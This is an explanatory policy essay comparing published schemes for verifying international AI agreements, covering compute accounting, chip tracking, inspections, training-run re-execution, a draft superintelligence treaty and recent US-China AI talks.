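# Taxonomies of verification targets for international AI agreements: a comparison

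## What verifying an AI agreement means

Verification is how one party to an agreement determines whether another is complying. In an international AI agreement, the parties would be states, and their commitments might cover how large a model their companies may train, which tests a model must pass before release, or which military decisions a machine may make alone. The leading AI powers have no such agreement that includes verification, but governance researchers and arms-control analysts have published many proposals for verifying one since 2023. Each proposal starts by dividing AI development into things an outsider could examine, such as chips, data centers, training runs, models, people or weapons, but they divide it differently.

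Definitions of verification vary slightly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines it as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Attesting to actions requires slightly more than determining them. A state that checks a rival has to convince itself, while an international agency also has to convince everyone else.

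### Declarations and checks

Most of the vocabulary comes from arms control. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Twice a year each side gave the other a declaration, meaning a report on its own forces: how many missiles, bombers and launchers it had, and where. American inspectors could then travel to a Russian missile base, receive a list showing the number of warheads on each missile there, pick one missile and count. During that visit Russia was the Prover, the party showing that it complies, and the United States was the Verifier, the party checking. When Russian inspectors came to an American base, the roles swapped. (Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for monitoring large training runs uses the same two terms, which come from computer science.)

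A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. The warhead count tested whether everything in a declaration was true. It could not show whether anything had been left out, because a missile hidden in a forest would not be on any list or at any base that inspectors visited. To look for omissions, each side relied largely on national technical means, which are satellites, radars and other monitoring tools that a state operates itself and can use without permission from the state it observes. The treaty barred both sides from interfering with these tools. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, but the tools kept working.

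An AI declaration might list chips, data centers and training runs. Counting the chips in a declared building would test whether the list is correct. Checking that the list is complete would mean determining whether undeclared buildings exist, and researchers disagree a great deal about how hard that would be.

### From chip to weapon

AI development happens in stages, and verifiers can check any of them. First, a company such as NVIDIA designs the chips and a specialized factory makes them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Operators then install thousands of these chips in a data center, a building that supplies them with electricity, cooling and fast network links.

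A developer carries out a training run there. For weeks or months, the chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust, in small steps, the billions of numbers that make up a model, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, and a copy fits on ordinary storage drives. The developer or an outside tester then evaluates what the model can do and how it behaves. The next stage is inference, which means running the trained model to produce outputs. The last stage is use, where those outputs drive a chatbot, a programming tool or a targeting system.

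In practice, these stages overlap. Developers keep training models after release, and they evaluate them during training as well as after it. Much training now also involves a lot of inference, because the model generates attempts at a task and then learns from the graded results. A rule that treats training and inference differently has to account for inference that happens during training.

Two units describe the amount of computing involved. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that performs as well as one NVIDIA H100, a data-center chip from 2022 that can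 perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second in a number format common in training.

Dividing a training run's total FLOP by the FLOP per second that each chip achieves gives the number of chip-seconds the run needs, so a limit on the size of a run is also, roughly, a limit on chips multiplied by time. If the chips achieve a plausible 40% of their peak speed, each H100 contributes 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, and a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needs 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> chip-seconds, or about 2,900 H100s for 100 days. A run of that size is small by current standards, since the largest AI data centers hold hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents.

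### Target, mechanism, claim and party

A treaty might ban training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and use a power meter on the supply line of one data center to check compliance. The training run is the verification target, which is what the parties to the treaty want to know about. The claim is that no training run above the limit took place at that data center. The power meter is the mechanism, meaning the method or technology for checking. The party doing the checking is whoever reads the meter, perhaps a rival state, an international inspectorate, the electricity company or the owner of the building.

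Whether the data center is itself the verification target depends on the treaty. Under a ban on large training runs, it is only where the meter is installed. A treaty that capped the size of data centers would make it the target, and the same meter would test a different claim, such as that the site never draws more than 50 megawatts.

A meter can show that a site used too little energy for the forbidden run, but not what a larger site used its energy for. Including servers and cooling, 2,900 H100s draw roughly 4 megawatts, or about 10 gigawatt-hours over 100 days. A site full of H100s that used only a small fraction of that energy cannot have hosted the forbidden run. At a 400-megawatt site, the run would account for 1% of the reading. The rest could be inference for paying customers or a hundred smaller training runs, and the reading would be the same.

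Large training runs have a recognizable profile of high, sustained power consumption. Ansari cites BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. But climate simulations and financial modelling can produce similar meter readings, and Ansari found no published study that measures how often power-based detection raises a false alarm. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that even a tamper-detecting meter cannot be used to verify what is being computed.

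A published list can be organized by mechanism, target, claim or party, and all four kinds of list could describe the same arrangement at the same building. A list of mechanisms has an entry for "power meters". A list of targets has an entry for "data centers", with power meters under it as one of several tools. A list of claims includes "no training run above the limit" and may never mention meters. A list of parties includes "inspectorates" and "electricity companies".

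Existing lists also mix the categories. Ansari's taxonomy groups 20 hardware-level mechanisms by function into monitoring, verification and enforcement. One of them is know-your-customer rules, under which cloud companies check the identity of whoever rents their chips. This entry is distinguished by who does the checking and involves hardly any hardware. The UN board names four routes to verification: human-led audits, software mechanisms, hardware mechanisms and whistleblower protections. The software and hardware mechanisms are kinds of technology, while the other two routes depend on who is able to inspect or report. The board's separate list of what could be verified includes compute capacities, data usage, location and whether a system serves a particular industry, so it combines physical stocks with claims about behavior.

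An engineer estimating what can be built needs a different list from a diplomat drafting an article of the agreement, so I don't think any of this is a mistake.

The number of entries in a scheme is a poor guide to its coverage, and two schemes that seem to disagree may only be using different criteria to sort their entries. Schemes also use terms differently. Ansari classifies power meters as "monitoring" and reserves "verification" for proving that a claim of compliance is true, but the broader sense of "verification" includes both.

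### Why most schemes start with compute

Arms-control analysts had categorized checks on military AI before 2023, but most newer schemes put compute first, meaning the computing power used to develop or run AI and the chips that supply it. The usual argument for this, which Ansari takes from earlier work by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and their colleagues, rests on three properties of compute.

Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller or a government can deny someone access to it. For example, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It is also quantifiable, in FLOP or in numbers of chips, so a treaty can set a limit and a Verifier can check measurements against it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that frontier AI requires compute, and that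 few companies control it.

Compute is favored as a verification target partly because the other ingredients do badly on the same tests. Data, algorithms and model weights are easy to copy, and copying leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. An engineer can also memorize an algorithm and take it elsewhere. The UN board judges current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliable about them to another party, which makes it hard to verify the finished model directly.

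The argument has weak points. Excludability makes chips useful for enforcement, but the UN board observes that it also makes them contested. A state already subject to export controls may see a chip inventory as a list of targets for the next round. FLOP are also only a proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, and a developer can improve a model with little compute by training it on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers can also spread a run over several sites or rent capacity in another country. The training compute of frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed limit that only the largest runs reach today will cover much more ordinary runs in a few years.

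No government has shown that it can check compute figures against an unwilling party. Ansari compared the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three had relied on figures reported by developers (declarations, in arms-control terms), with no independent technical means of verifying them. Ansari cites estimates that building verification into chips could take 18 months to four years of development, and that the chips could take another four years to spread widely. By then, chip manufacture may be less concentrated than it is now. Experts consulted by the UN board differed even more widely on hardware for checks between states. Optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it impossible.

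### Where US-China talks stand

Diplomacy has not reached this level of detail. American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of mid-2026, that was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Geneva dialogue did not continue under the next US administration.

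Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit later that month, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which nearly match. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that it was unclear what counts as an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

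Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's official account covered AI safety in one line, as Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how that would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

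Judging by these public statements, the two governments have not agreed on any verification. The military understanding would be especially hard to check because it concerns the last stage of the pipeline. Neither satellites nor chip counts could show whether an officer weighed a decision or just pressed a button. The incident channel amounts to a declaration that nobody checks for completeness, since each side would decide for itself what to report.

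Pre-deployment testing is a more promising subject, because a test produces a result that two governments could compare. Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). But the Asia Society analysis found that neither government had a body with both the skill to test models and the authority to act on the results. In the United States, the government center with the most expertise tests companies' models under voluntary arrangements and cannot block a release. According to the analysis, one to two years of work would likely yield a patchwork of expert channels and narrow confidence-building measures, probably beginning with cybersecurity and biological misuse, rather than a single arms-control treaty.

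## Schemes organized by the violation to be caught

Four schemes published between August 2024 and July 2026 decide what to verify by starting from the violation. They ask, in some form, what a state would have to do to break a limit on AI development it had signed, and where another state could notice. Aaron Scher co-wrote two of the schemes, Peter Barnett co-wrote two, and the newest takes its main division from an older one, so agreement among the four counts for less than it would if they were independent.

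### Ten methods, sorted by access

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) name two violations verifiers would need to catch. An unauthorized data center breaks agreed limits on the size, networking or location of computing facilities. An unauthorized training run breaks agreed rules on development, for example by exceeding a FLOP limit, lacking a license or using a forbidden algorithm. These roughly match the two ways a declaration can fail, since a hidden data center makes it incomplete and a forbidden run inside a declared data center makes it incorrect.

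The authors count something as a verification method only if it could directly detect a party that is actively hiding a violation. They also want the warning to come before the cheater gains a meaningful advantage. They reviewed the literature on AI and on older arms-control agreements, interviewed experts informally and settled on ten methods. They also describe a way around each one.

| Method | Whose agreement it needs | What it looks for | How a cheater might evade it |
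|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Nobody's | Cooling equipment and heat, seen from satellites or aircraft | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
| Whistleblowers | Nobody's | Insiders' reports of hidden sites or projects | Keep the project small and secret |
| Energy monitoring | Nobody's | Power use that suggests many chips | Put the data center inside a power plant |
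| Customs data analysis | Nobody's | More chip imports than the declared sites need | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Nobody's | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Data center inspections | The suspected state's | Chip identifiers, activity logs, signs of tampering | Hide hardware, or doctor the logs |
| Chip factory inspections | The suspected state's | The number and type of chips made | Hide production capacity |
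| AI developer inspections | The suspected state's | Unlicensed code, missing safeguards | Hide code, or move the work to an organization not registered as a developer |
| Chip location tracking | Chip-making states' and manufacturers' | Where each chip is | Alter the chip, or fake its location |
| Chip-based reporting | Chip-making states' and manufacturers' | Chips connected or used in forbidden ways | Modify the chip's built-in software, or spread the training out |

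Wasil and colleagues sort by access because access determines which methods a worried government can use. If the United States suspects a country that has signed no agreement, it can still study satellite images, follow chip shipments and pay for tips, so it can use the methods in the first five rows. If the country has joined an agreement that provides for inspections, inspectors can enter its facilities. If the main chip-making countries have also agreed on rules for hardware, the chips can be used for monitoring. Methods earlier in the order also tend to be closer to ready. Governments already run customs checks and buy satellite images, while the two chip-based methods need more research and would not cover chips that companies have already sold.

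Access also matters for a reason the paper leaves mostly implicit. Methods that need nobody's consent are good at finding buildings and hardware but poor at determining what the hardware is doing. A satellite can find an unauthorized data center, but it can't distinguish a licensed training run from an unlicensed one. Energy monitoring is a partial exception, since it can raise suspicion about a known data center that uses far more power than its reported work requires. Even on-site inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to catch a forbidden run. So finding unauthorized data centers is largely a job for a state's own intelligence services, while detecting unauthorized runs depends largely on inspectors and chip designers.

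Some of the placements are debatable. Wasil and colleagues extend the term "national technical means" beyond the satellites and radars of New START to all five methods that need no consent, including whistleblowers. But a government determined to cheat can cut its employees off from outside contact. The paper proposes countering this with regular face-to-face staff interviews, which need the suspected state's permission.

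The authors expect every method to fail sometimes and hope that the strengths of one will cover the weaknesses of another. This works best when the methods fail for different reasons. A secretive site could evade satellites, power monitoring and whistleblowers all at once simply because it is small. Customs and financial records are more useful complements here because they reveal the chips before anyone installs them.

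Wasil and colleagues describe their list as a first step and do not claim it is systematic. A table in the paper has twelve rows because it splits chip-based reporting in two and lists national intelligence services separately.

### From locating chips to ruling out a training run

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is more explicit than a list of ten methods about how a Verifier would get from one finding to the next. Scher and Thiergart wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. They examine how the American and Chinese governments could check each other under a bilateral agreement. They assume a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on evasion, and they want verification to make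 cheating vastly more expensive, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

The methods are grouped by goal: locating AI compute, showing that known compute is not being used for a large training run, and confirming that evaluations of a model are authentic.

To rule out a training run, the parties first have to locate the compute. In the low-tech method, a state declares its AI data centers, and inspectors count the chips and use cameras to check that none leave. In the high-tech method, each chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies shows roughly where it is. The parties then set aside hardware that could not support a large run, such as most ordinary processors and perhaps very small clusters. The operator has to show that the remaining chips were used for something permitted.

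The same run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, which is 29% of the available chip-time at a declared site with 10,000 H100s. If the operator can prove what the chips were doing for 90% of the time, the remaining 10% is too little for the run. Scher and Thiergart call this argument compute accounting.

Accounting for the use of declared chips works only if the state has declared all its chips. If it has 3,000 undeclared H100s in another city, it can do the whole training run there without affecting the declared site's accounts. Unexplained compute also adds up across sites. Three sites with 10,000 H100s each and 10% of their compute unexplained have a combined gap equal to 3,000 H100s, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

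Different ways of showing what chips were doing give different kinds of evidence. A Verifier can rerun samples of a declared job on computers that both parties trust and compare the results. A match shows that the job took place, but not exactly how much computation it used. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in theory may take 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in practice, and a Prover might hide other work in the difference.

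The alternative is to make a large training run impossible. Inspectors could limit the flow of data between small groups of chips, such as groups of 128. Training a large model in the usual way requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, while answering text questions doesn't. If the limit holds, what each group was doing matters much less, and the Verifier never needs to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this is among the most promising options if states need verification soon, but they warn that better distributed training methods could defeat it.

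Authenticating evaluations is somewhat separate from the chain. A Verifier who tests another state's model needs to know that it is the right model. The test also has to keep the model's weights secret from the Verifier and the test questions secret from the other state, and it has to measure what it is supposed to measure. For the first two problems, Scher and Thiergart suggest a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that runs only code both parties have approved. It can compute a short digital fingerprint of the model. If the fingerprint during the evaluation matches the one in deployment, the Verifier has tested the model that is in use.

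When the paper was written, NVIDIA's version worked on only one chip at a time and was not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks. Even if the fingerprint matches, the state may have a stronger model that it never submitted. To detect such a model, the paper relies on intelligence about which systems the state has deployed. The quality of the tests is also still a problem. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the paper says that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

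A fourth group of methods serves many goals. Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal almost any kind of violation, including ones that no instrument measures, and they need no new technology. More speculatively, two states could build an AI system that both trust, let it examine secret code or weights, and allow it to report only whether the rules were followed. They could also keep a model's weights inside one closely guarded data center, so that inspectors know where every copy is running. The catalog has 114 mechanisms, including this group.

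Scher and Thiergart call their goals illustrations. They write that an agreement would ideally restrict dangerous AI development itself, perhaps by requiring a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe). But researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to define "dangerous" in a way that an inspector could check, so the size of a training run serves as a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart chose the location of compute because so many other checks depend on it, and evaluations because international dialogues and existing regulations already call for them. MIRI's later summary still describes the three goals as illustrative.

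Wasil and colleagues treat access as a condition that determines which methods are available. For Scher and Thiergart, it is also something a state can offer when the technology isn't ready. An inspector who reads all the code on a cluster needs no new technology, but sees some of the state's most valuable secrets. A secure processor attached to each chip could reveal much less, but it would take years to develop. A state that wants an agreement soon would therefore have to let foreigners see more.

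### A draft treaty

A year later, Scher and three MIRI colleagues turned these ideas into treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until there is a safe way to do it. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, and a technical body would run the monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist, but the draft is still useful for comparing schemes because a treaty article has to state exactly what it controls.

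The agreement controls training runs, chip clusters, chip production, chip use and some research. Article IV prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and does not restrict those below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. For a run between the two limits, developers must submit the code, the training data and a compute estimate in advance, and may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Further training of models that existed before the agreement has a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the main limit, and no treaty could recall the many whose weights were publicly available.

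Enforcing Article IV requires knowing where the chips are, so Article V would give each country 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility. The number 16 follows from the training limits. Under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with unmonitored chips could do small training runs, but a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

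The other rules in Article V seem designed to prevent expected forms of cheating. Each country must update its register of clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, so nobody can write off working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

Article VI covers the production of new chips. Monitors would track each AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared facility, and any factory where this isn't possible would have to stop making AI chips. Members could expect approval to buy chips from one another, but not to buy chipmaking machines. A chip is useful for a few years, while a country that built up its own factories and then withdrew could keep producing chips for much longer.

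Once the chips are in declared facilities, Article VII governs how they are used. Monitoring options include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, features built into the chips, and reruns of declared work. If these measures can't rule out prohibited activity, the operator must switch the chips off and inspectors must confirm they stay off.

Article X is meant to catch whatever the other articles miss. Members may use their own satellites and other monitoring tools, and may not interfere with each other's. Whistleblowers and their families can receive asylum. Members can also request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The host country has to grant access within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

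Each challenge inspection requires consensus on the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Read literally, this rule lets either country block inspections of its own territory, where the agreement most needs them. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run independent verification efforts and requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with them. Scher and colleagues expect each country to insist on its own analysis anyway. But between the two countries, the search for undeclared sites would then rest mainly on intelligence work, much as it did under New START.

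Evaluations have a smaller role here than in the 2024 paper. Under Article XIII, the technical body would test legally trained models to find out what a given amount of training can now produce, and could propose lower limits if the results were worrying. These tests are meant to check whether the rules are still adequate, while the other articles cover catching violations.

### Following one chip

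Legal detail aside, the draft's approach to chips is to locate existing ones, track new ones and monitor how all of them are used. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, generalize this division, which they credit to Scher and colleagues. Their principle is that any computing capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under a control regime, meaning an arrangement that detects and stops violations. They leave the capacity threshold to be set in each agreement.

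In their scheme a chip starts out as either a new chip or an existing chip. It can end up in a monitored facility, or it can contribute to a violation. Four arrows connect these states:

- **New chips → monitored facility.** Every new chip that matters should make this move. If some don't, the problem is uncontrolled acquisition.
- **Existing chips → monitored facility.** Most make this move when a country declares them on joining. The rest are hidden capacity, which someone has to find.
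- **Monitored facility → violation.** This is escape from the control regime, and it should never happen. The word refers to what a facility does with its chips. It has nothing to do with an AI system getting loose.
- **Existing chips → violation.** Hidden chips can take this route directly if enough of them work together.

Suppose a chip is made in Taiwan after an agreement takes effect. Monitors record it at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a rack in a declared data center. There, cameras watch it, sensors measure its power use and network traffic, and the Verifier reruns samples of its declared work. If doubts remain, the operator turns it off. In the worst case, someone cuts the power to the whole building, which is easy because all the chips are in one place.

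If thieves take the same chip off a truck on the way to the data center, it leaves the tracking system and joins the hidden chips. One chip can do little harm, but the thieves may have a warehouse with thousands more. A sales record, a satellite image or an informant may lead inspectors to the warehouse, where they either bring the chips under monitoring or dismantle them. Otherwise, the chips can be used in a forbidden training run without anyone at a monitored facility noticing anything unusual. A chip that someone bought in 2024 and never declared is in the same position from the day the agreement begins.

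The stolen chip also shows how the sub-problems depend on each other. If verifiers tracked new chips perfectly, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when a country joins. Any leak in the supply chain means they have to keep searching. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden capacity to be the first of the three to become unmanageable as dangerous training requires fewer chips, and they find that eight existing proposals cover it less than they cover escape.

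The scheme's main strength is that its routes are exhaustive if its assumptions hold. Any chip is either new or already in circulation, and either monitored or not. If every violation requires a large number of AI chips, then every violation must follow one of these routes. The other three schemes have no comparable argument. Wasil and colleagues, for example, list ten methods and two violations but don't show that there are no others.

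The assumptions leave out a good deal, though. The scheme covers specialized AI chips but not consumer graphics cards. It tracks hardware, so it would miss an engineer carrying a copy of a model's weights out of a monitored facility, because no chip changes state. The largest omission, which Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, is how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If the people who recorded the chip at the factory and cut the power in the story above work for the government that wants to cheat, the scheme's arrows provide very little assurance. Wasil and colleagues' question about whose consent each method needs is more useful here, and a negotiator would want both schemes.

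### Which violations make the list

A major advantage of starting with violations is that every check has a purpose. A list of mechanisms might simply include a power meter, but these schemes include it because an operator might be running more than it declared. Designers then have to consider how that operator would respond to the meter. The rule on broken chips came from this reasoning. Starting with violations also makes wasted effort easier to spot, since better logs at a declared data center don't help find a hidden warehouse.

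The weakness of this approach is that it gives users no way to determine whether the list of violations is complete. Wasil and colleagues leave forbidden deployment and skipped safety evaluations to future work, so a state that trained a legal model and then used it in a prohibited way would commit neither of the two violations they cover. Scher and Thiergart focus on the initial training of large models and warn that agreements may later need to cover inference and further training.

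The draft treaty limits further training but places few restrictions on inference. In August 2025, its authors judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to bring superintelligence much closer. Models have become far more capable since then. The authors also write that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and that inference is much harder to check.

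Koopmanschap and Barten give an exhaustive list of routes to a violation, but they take the definition of a violation from the agreement in force and track only quantities of chips above its threshold. If a treaty banned something that a model can do on a handful of chips, such as helping to design a weapon, a state could break it using too few chips for the scheme to track.

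## Schemes that account for all large uses of computing power

The Verifier can have the Prover explain every large use of its chips, and treat whatever remains unexplained as a possible violation. A Verifier that works from a list of violations can miss any that aren't on the list. Scher and Thiergart use this reasoning to rule out a forbidden training run. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) had already made the idea the basis of a whole scheme for verifying training, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) extended it to inference and to most rules about models, data or code.

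### Re-running part of a training run

Shavit proposes checks to give governments confidence that nobody is using large numbers of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. The checks would take place on the chip, at the data center and in the supply chain. They should not expose developers' models or data, or affect consumer devices.

Software built into the chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights in memory. The chip keeps a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the snapshot. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but if the owner later presents different weights, their hash won't match the stored one.

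The owner keeps a training transcript at the data center, containing the code, the settings, the data and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the run. When an inspector reads a hash from a chip, the owner has to produce a transcript that leads to weights with that hash. The Verifier then picks two neighboring checkpoints, repeats the training steps from the earlier one and checks whether the result matches the later one. The Verifier would do this on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both parties have secured, so that the developer's secrets do not leave it.

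In the supply chain, a directory records who owns each AI chip. Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so without the directory a state could collect chips that inspectors would never check.

Random sampling keeps the chip inspections manageable. Suppose a country has 290,000 H100s, and a forbidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP occupies 2,900 of them, or 1%. If inspectors read the logs of 300 randomly chosen chips, the chance that they miss every chip involved is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. If the country had ten times as many chips, they would need to sample about ten times as many to detect the same run equally reliably.

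Sampling is less reliable for the re-runs. If a transcript has 1,000 segments, repeating ten of them takes about 1% of the original computation. When a third of the segments are false, ten random picks will include at least one false segment 98% of the time. But a Prover could join records of two real training runs so that only the segment at the join is false, and ten picks would include it only 1% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that take little computation and that the Verifier can apply to every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

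A Prover might also forge a transcript for a run that never happened, by choosing starting weights or training data that make the steps produce the result it wants. The best-tested defense is to make the starting weights and the order of the data verifiably random, so that the Prover can't choose them. But nobody can shuffle the data in advance if the model generates it during training, as it does in much current training. For those runs, the Verifier would have to check how the model produced its data, and researchers have tested methods for this very little.

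### Four subgoals

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American policy research organization RAND, start from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses for nuclear material. The IAEA checks that a state's declarations are correct and complete. For AI this isn't quite enough, because a state could carry out a forbidden training run and still declare all its activity correctly and completely. The Verifier also has to check that the declared activity follows the rules.

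Completeness can also fail in two ways, so the framework has four subgoals. A company might declare that it used a cluster (a group of connected chips) to train a medical model.

- **1.A, accuracy:** The declared use is what really happened. The company fails here if it was training a hacking model.
- **1.B, properties:** The declared use has the properties that the rules require. The company fails here if it did train the medical model but used forbidden biological data, and said so.
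- **2.A, known clusters:** Declared clusters have no undeclared large uses. The company fails here if it trained a second model on the same chips and left it out.
- **2.B, hidden clusters:** There are no undeclared large clusters. The company fails here if it has a warehouse full of chips that is on nobody's list.

The split is complete because every large use of compute is either declared or undeclared. An undeclared use must run on either a declared cluster or an undeclared one, and 2.A and 2.B rule out both. All large uses are therefore declared. By 1.A they happened as declared, and by 1.B the declared uses follow the rules, so every large use follows the rules. A real Verifier will be less than certain at each step, and so less than certain of the conclusion.

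Koopmanschap and Barten's routes to a violation are also exhaustive, but they track chips, whereas these subgoals cover what people do with chips. The framework therefore suits many more kinds of rule. The parties might cap training runs, require safety tests before a wide release, ban certain training data or promise to share a model with other countries. In each case, most of the work is finding out which models, data and code the Prover used. The rule itself affects only 1.B, where the Verifier runs whatever test the agreement requires. If that test measures danger poorly, the agreement will fail even if verification works perfectly.

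Baker and colleagues separate known clusters from hidden ones because the two problems need different tools. The separation adds nothing to the logic, but without it they would have had to list every pairing of a tool for one problem with a tool for the other.

Some agreements can be verified without meeting every subgoal. A cap on how many chips a country owns requires only a declaration of ownership and a search for hidden clusters, since it doesn't matter what the chips are doing. If a company promises to serve customers with a particular model and not a cheaper one, the Verifier needs to meet only the accuracy subgoal. A ban on certain kinds of training falls in between, because the Verifier needs to know how much compute went to training and how much to other uses, but doesn't need the details of those other uses.

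Shavit's scheme addresses the same targets for training, with one method for each subgoal. Verifiers re-run the training transcript to test its accuracy and examine it to check the run's properties. Hashes from the chips reveal undeclared runs on known clusters, and the directory of chip ownership guards against hidden clusters.

### Accounting for chip time

Compute accounting, which compares declared work with the capacity of known chips, can also cover known clusters without relying on features inside the chips. Measuring chip-hours is fairly easy, because an electricity meter on each server shows when the server is active. But the amount of work done in a chip-hour varies widely, because utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, ranges from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the code.

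Baker and colleagues offer three ways to deal with this. The simplest assumes that the operator ran its declared jobs efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilization)

For example, a site with 10,000 H100s has 24 million chip-hours available over 100 days. The operator declares jobs totalling 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and re-runs support the declaration. If the Verifier assumes 40% utilization, these jobs account for about 21.5 million chip-hours, or 90% of the total, which seems to leave too little for a forbidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

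But if the operator's engineers have secretly reached 50%, the declared jobs took only 17.2 million chip-hours. At that speed, the other 6.8 million chip-hours provide 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is enough for the forbidden run.

A careful Verifier will therefore assume a high utilization. But if it assumes 50% and an honest operator achieves only 40%, the operator can account for just 72% of its chip-hours and appears to be cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilization achievable in practice and helping honest operators reach it. Between rivals, this would mean sharing technology, perhaps for payment.

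Alternatively, the Verifier can use power draw and other measurements to estimate how many operations the chips performed, and compare that with the declared number. Repeated calculations complicate this comparison, a problem that also worries Scher and Thiergart. The Verifier would have to limit how many operations a chip may perform for each one that the job strictly needs. A strict limit wouldn't make inference less efficient, since it normally has no repeats, but training often repeats calculations and would become considerably less efficient if this were banned. The estimate is also difficult to make, because the energy per operation varies with the number format and the chip's speed and temperature.

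The third option compares physical signatures, the characteristic patterns of power use and data traffic that each job produces over time. The Verifier works out the signature the declared job should produce and checks that the chips produced it. This complements the first option, because a secret gain in efficiency would probably change the signature. Nobody yet knows how hard it would be to run a job in fewer chip-hours while imitating its normal signature.

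All three depend on accuracy checks. A Prover could claim to have run the same job twice. The duplicate would pass a re-run, since the job does give the claimed result, so the Verifier would have to look for duplicates separately. A Prover could also pad its declared code with pointless calculations that the chips never performed, which is harder to detect.

### Six Baker layers

Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of similar mechanisms, one for each subgoal, and they drew on the literature and 18 expert interviews to identify six layers. Compute accounting alone is not a layer, because it covers only known clusters. It becomes one when combined with re-runs, evaluations on trusted computers and a way to find hidden clusters.

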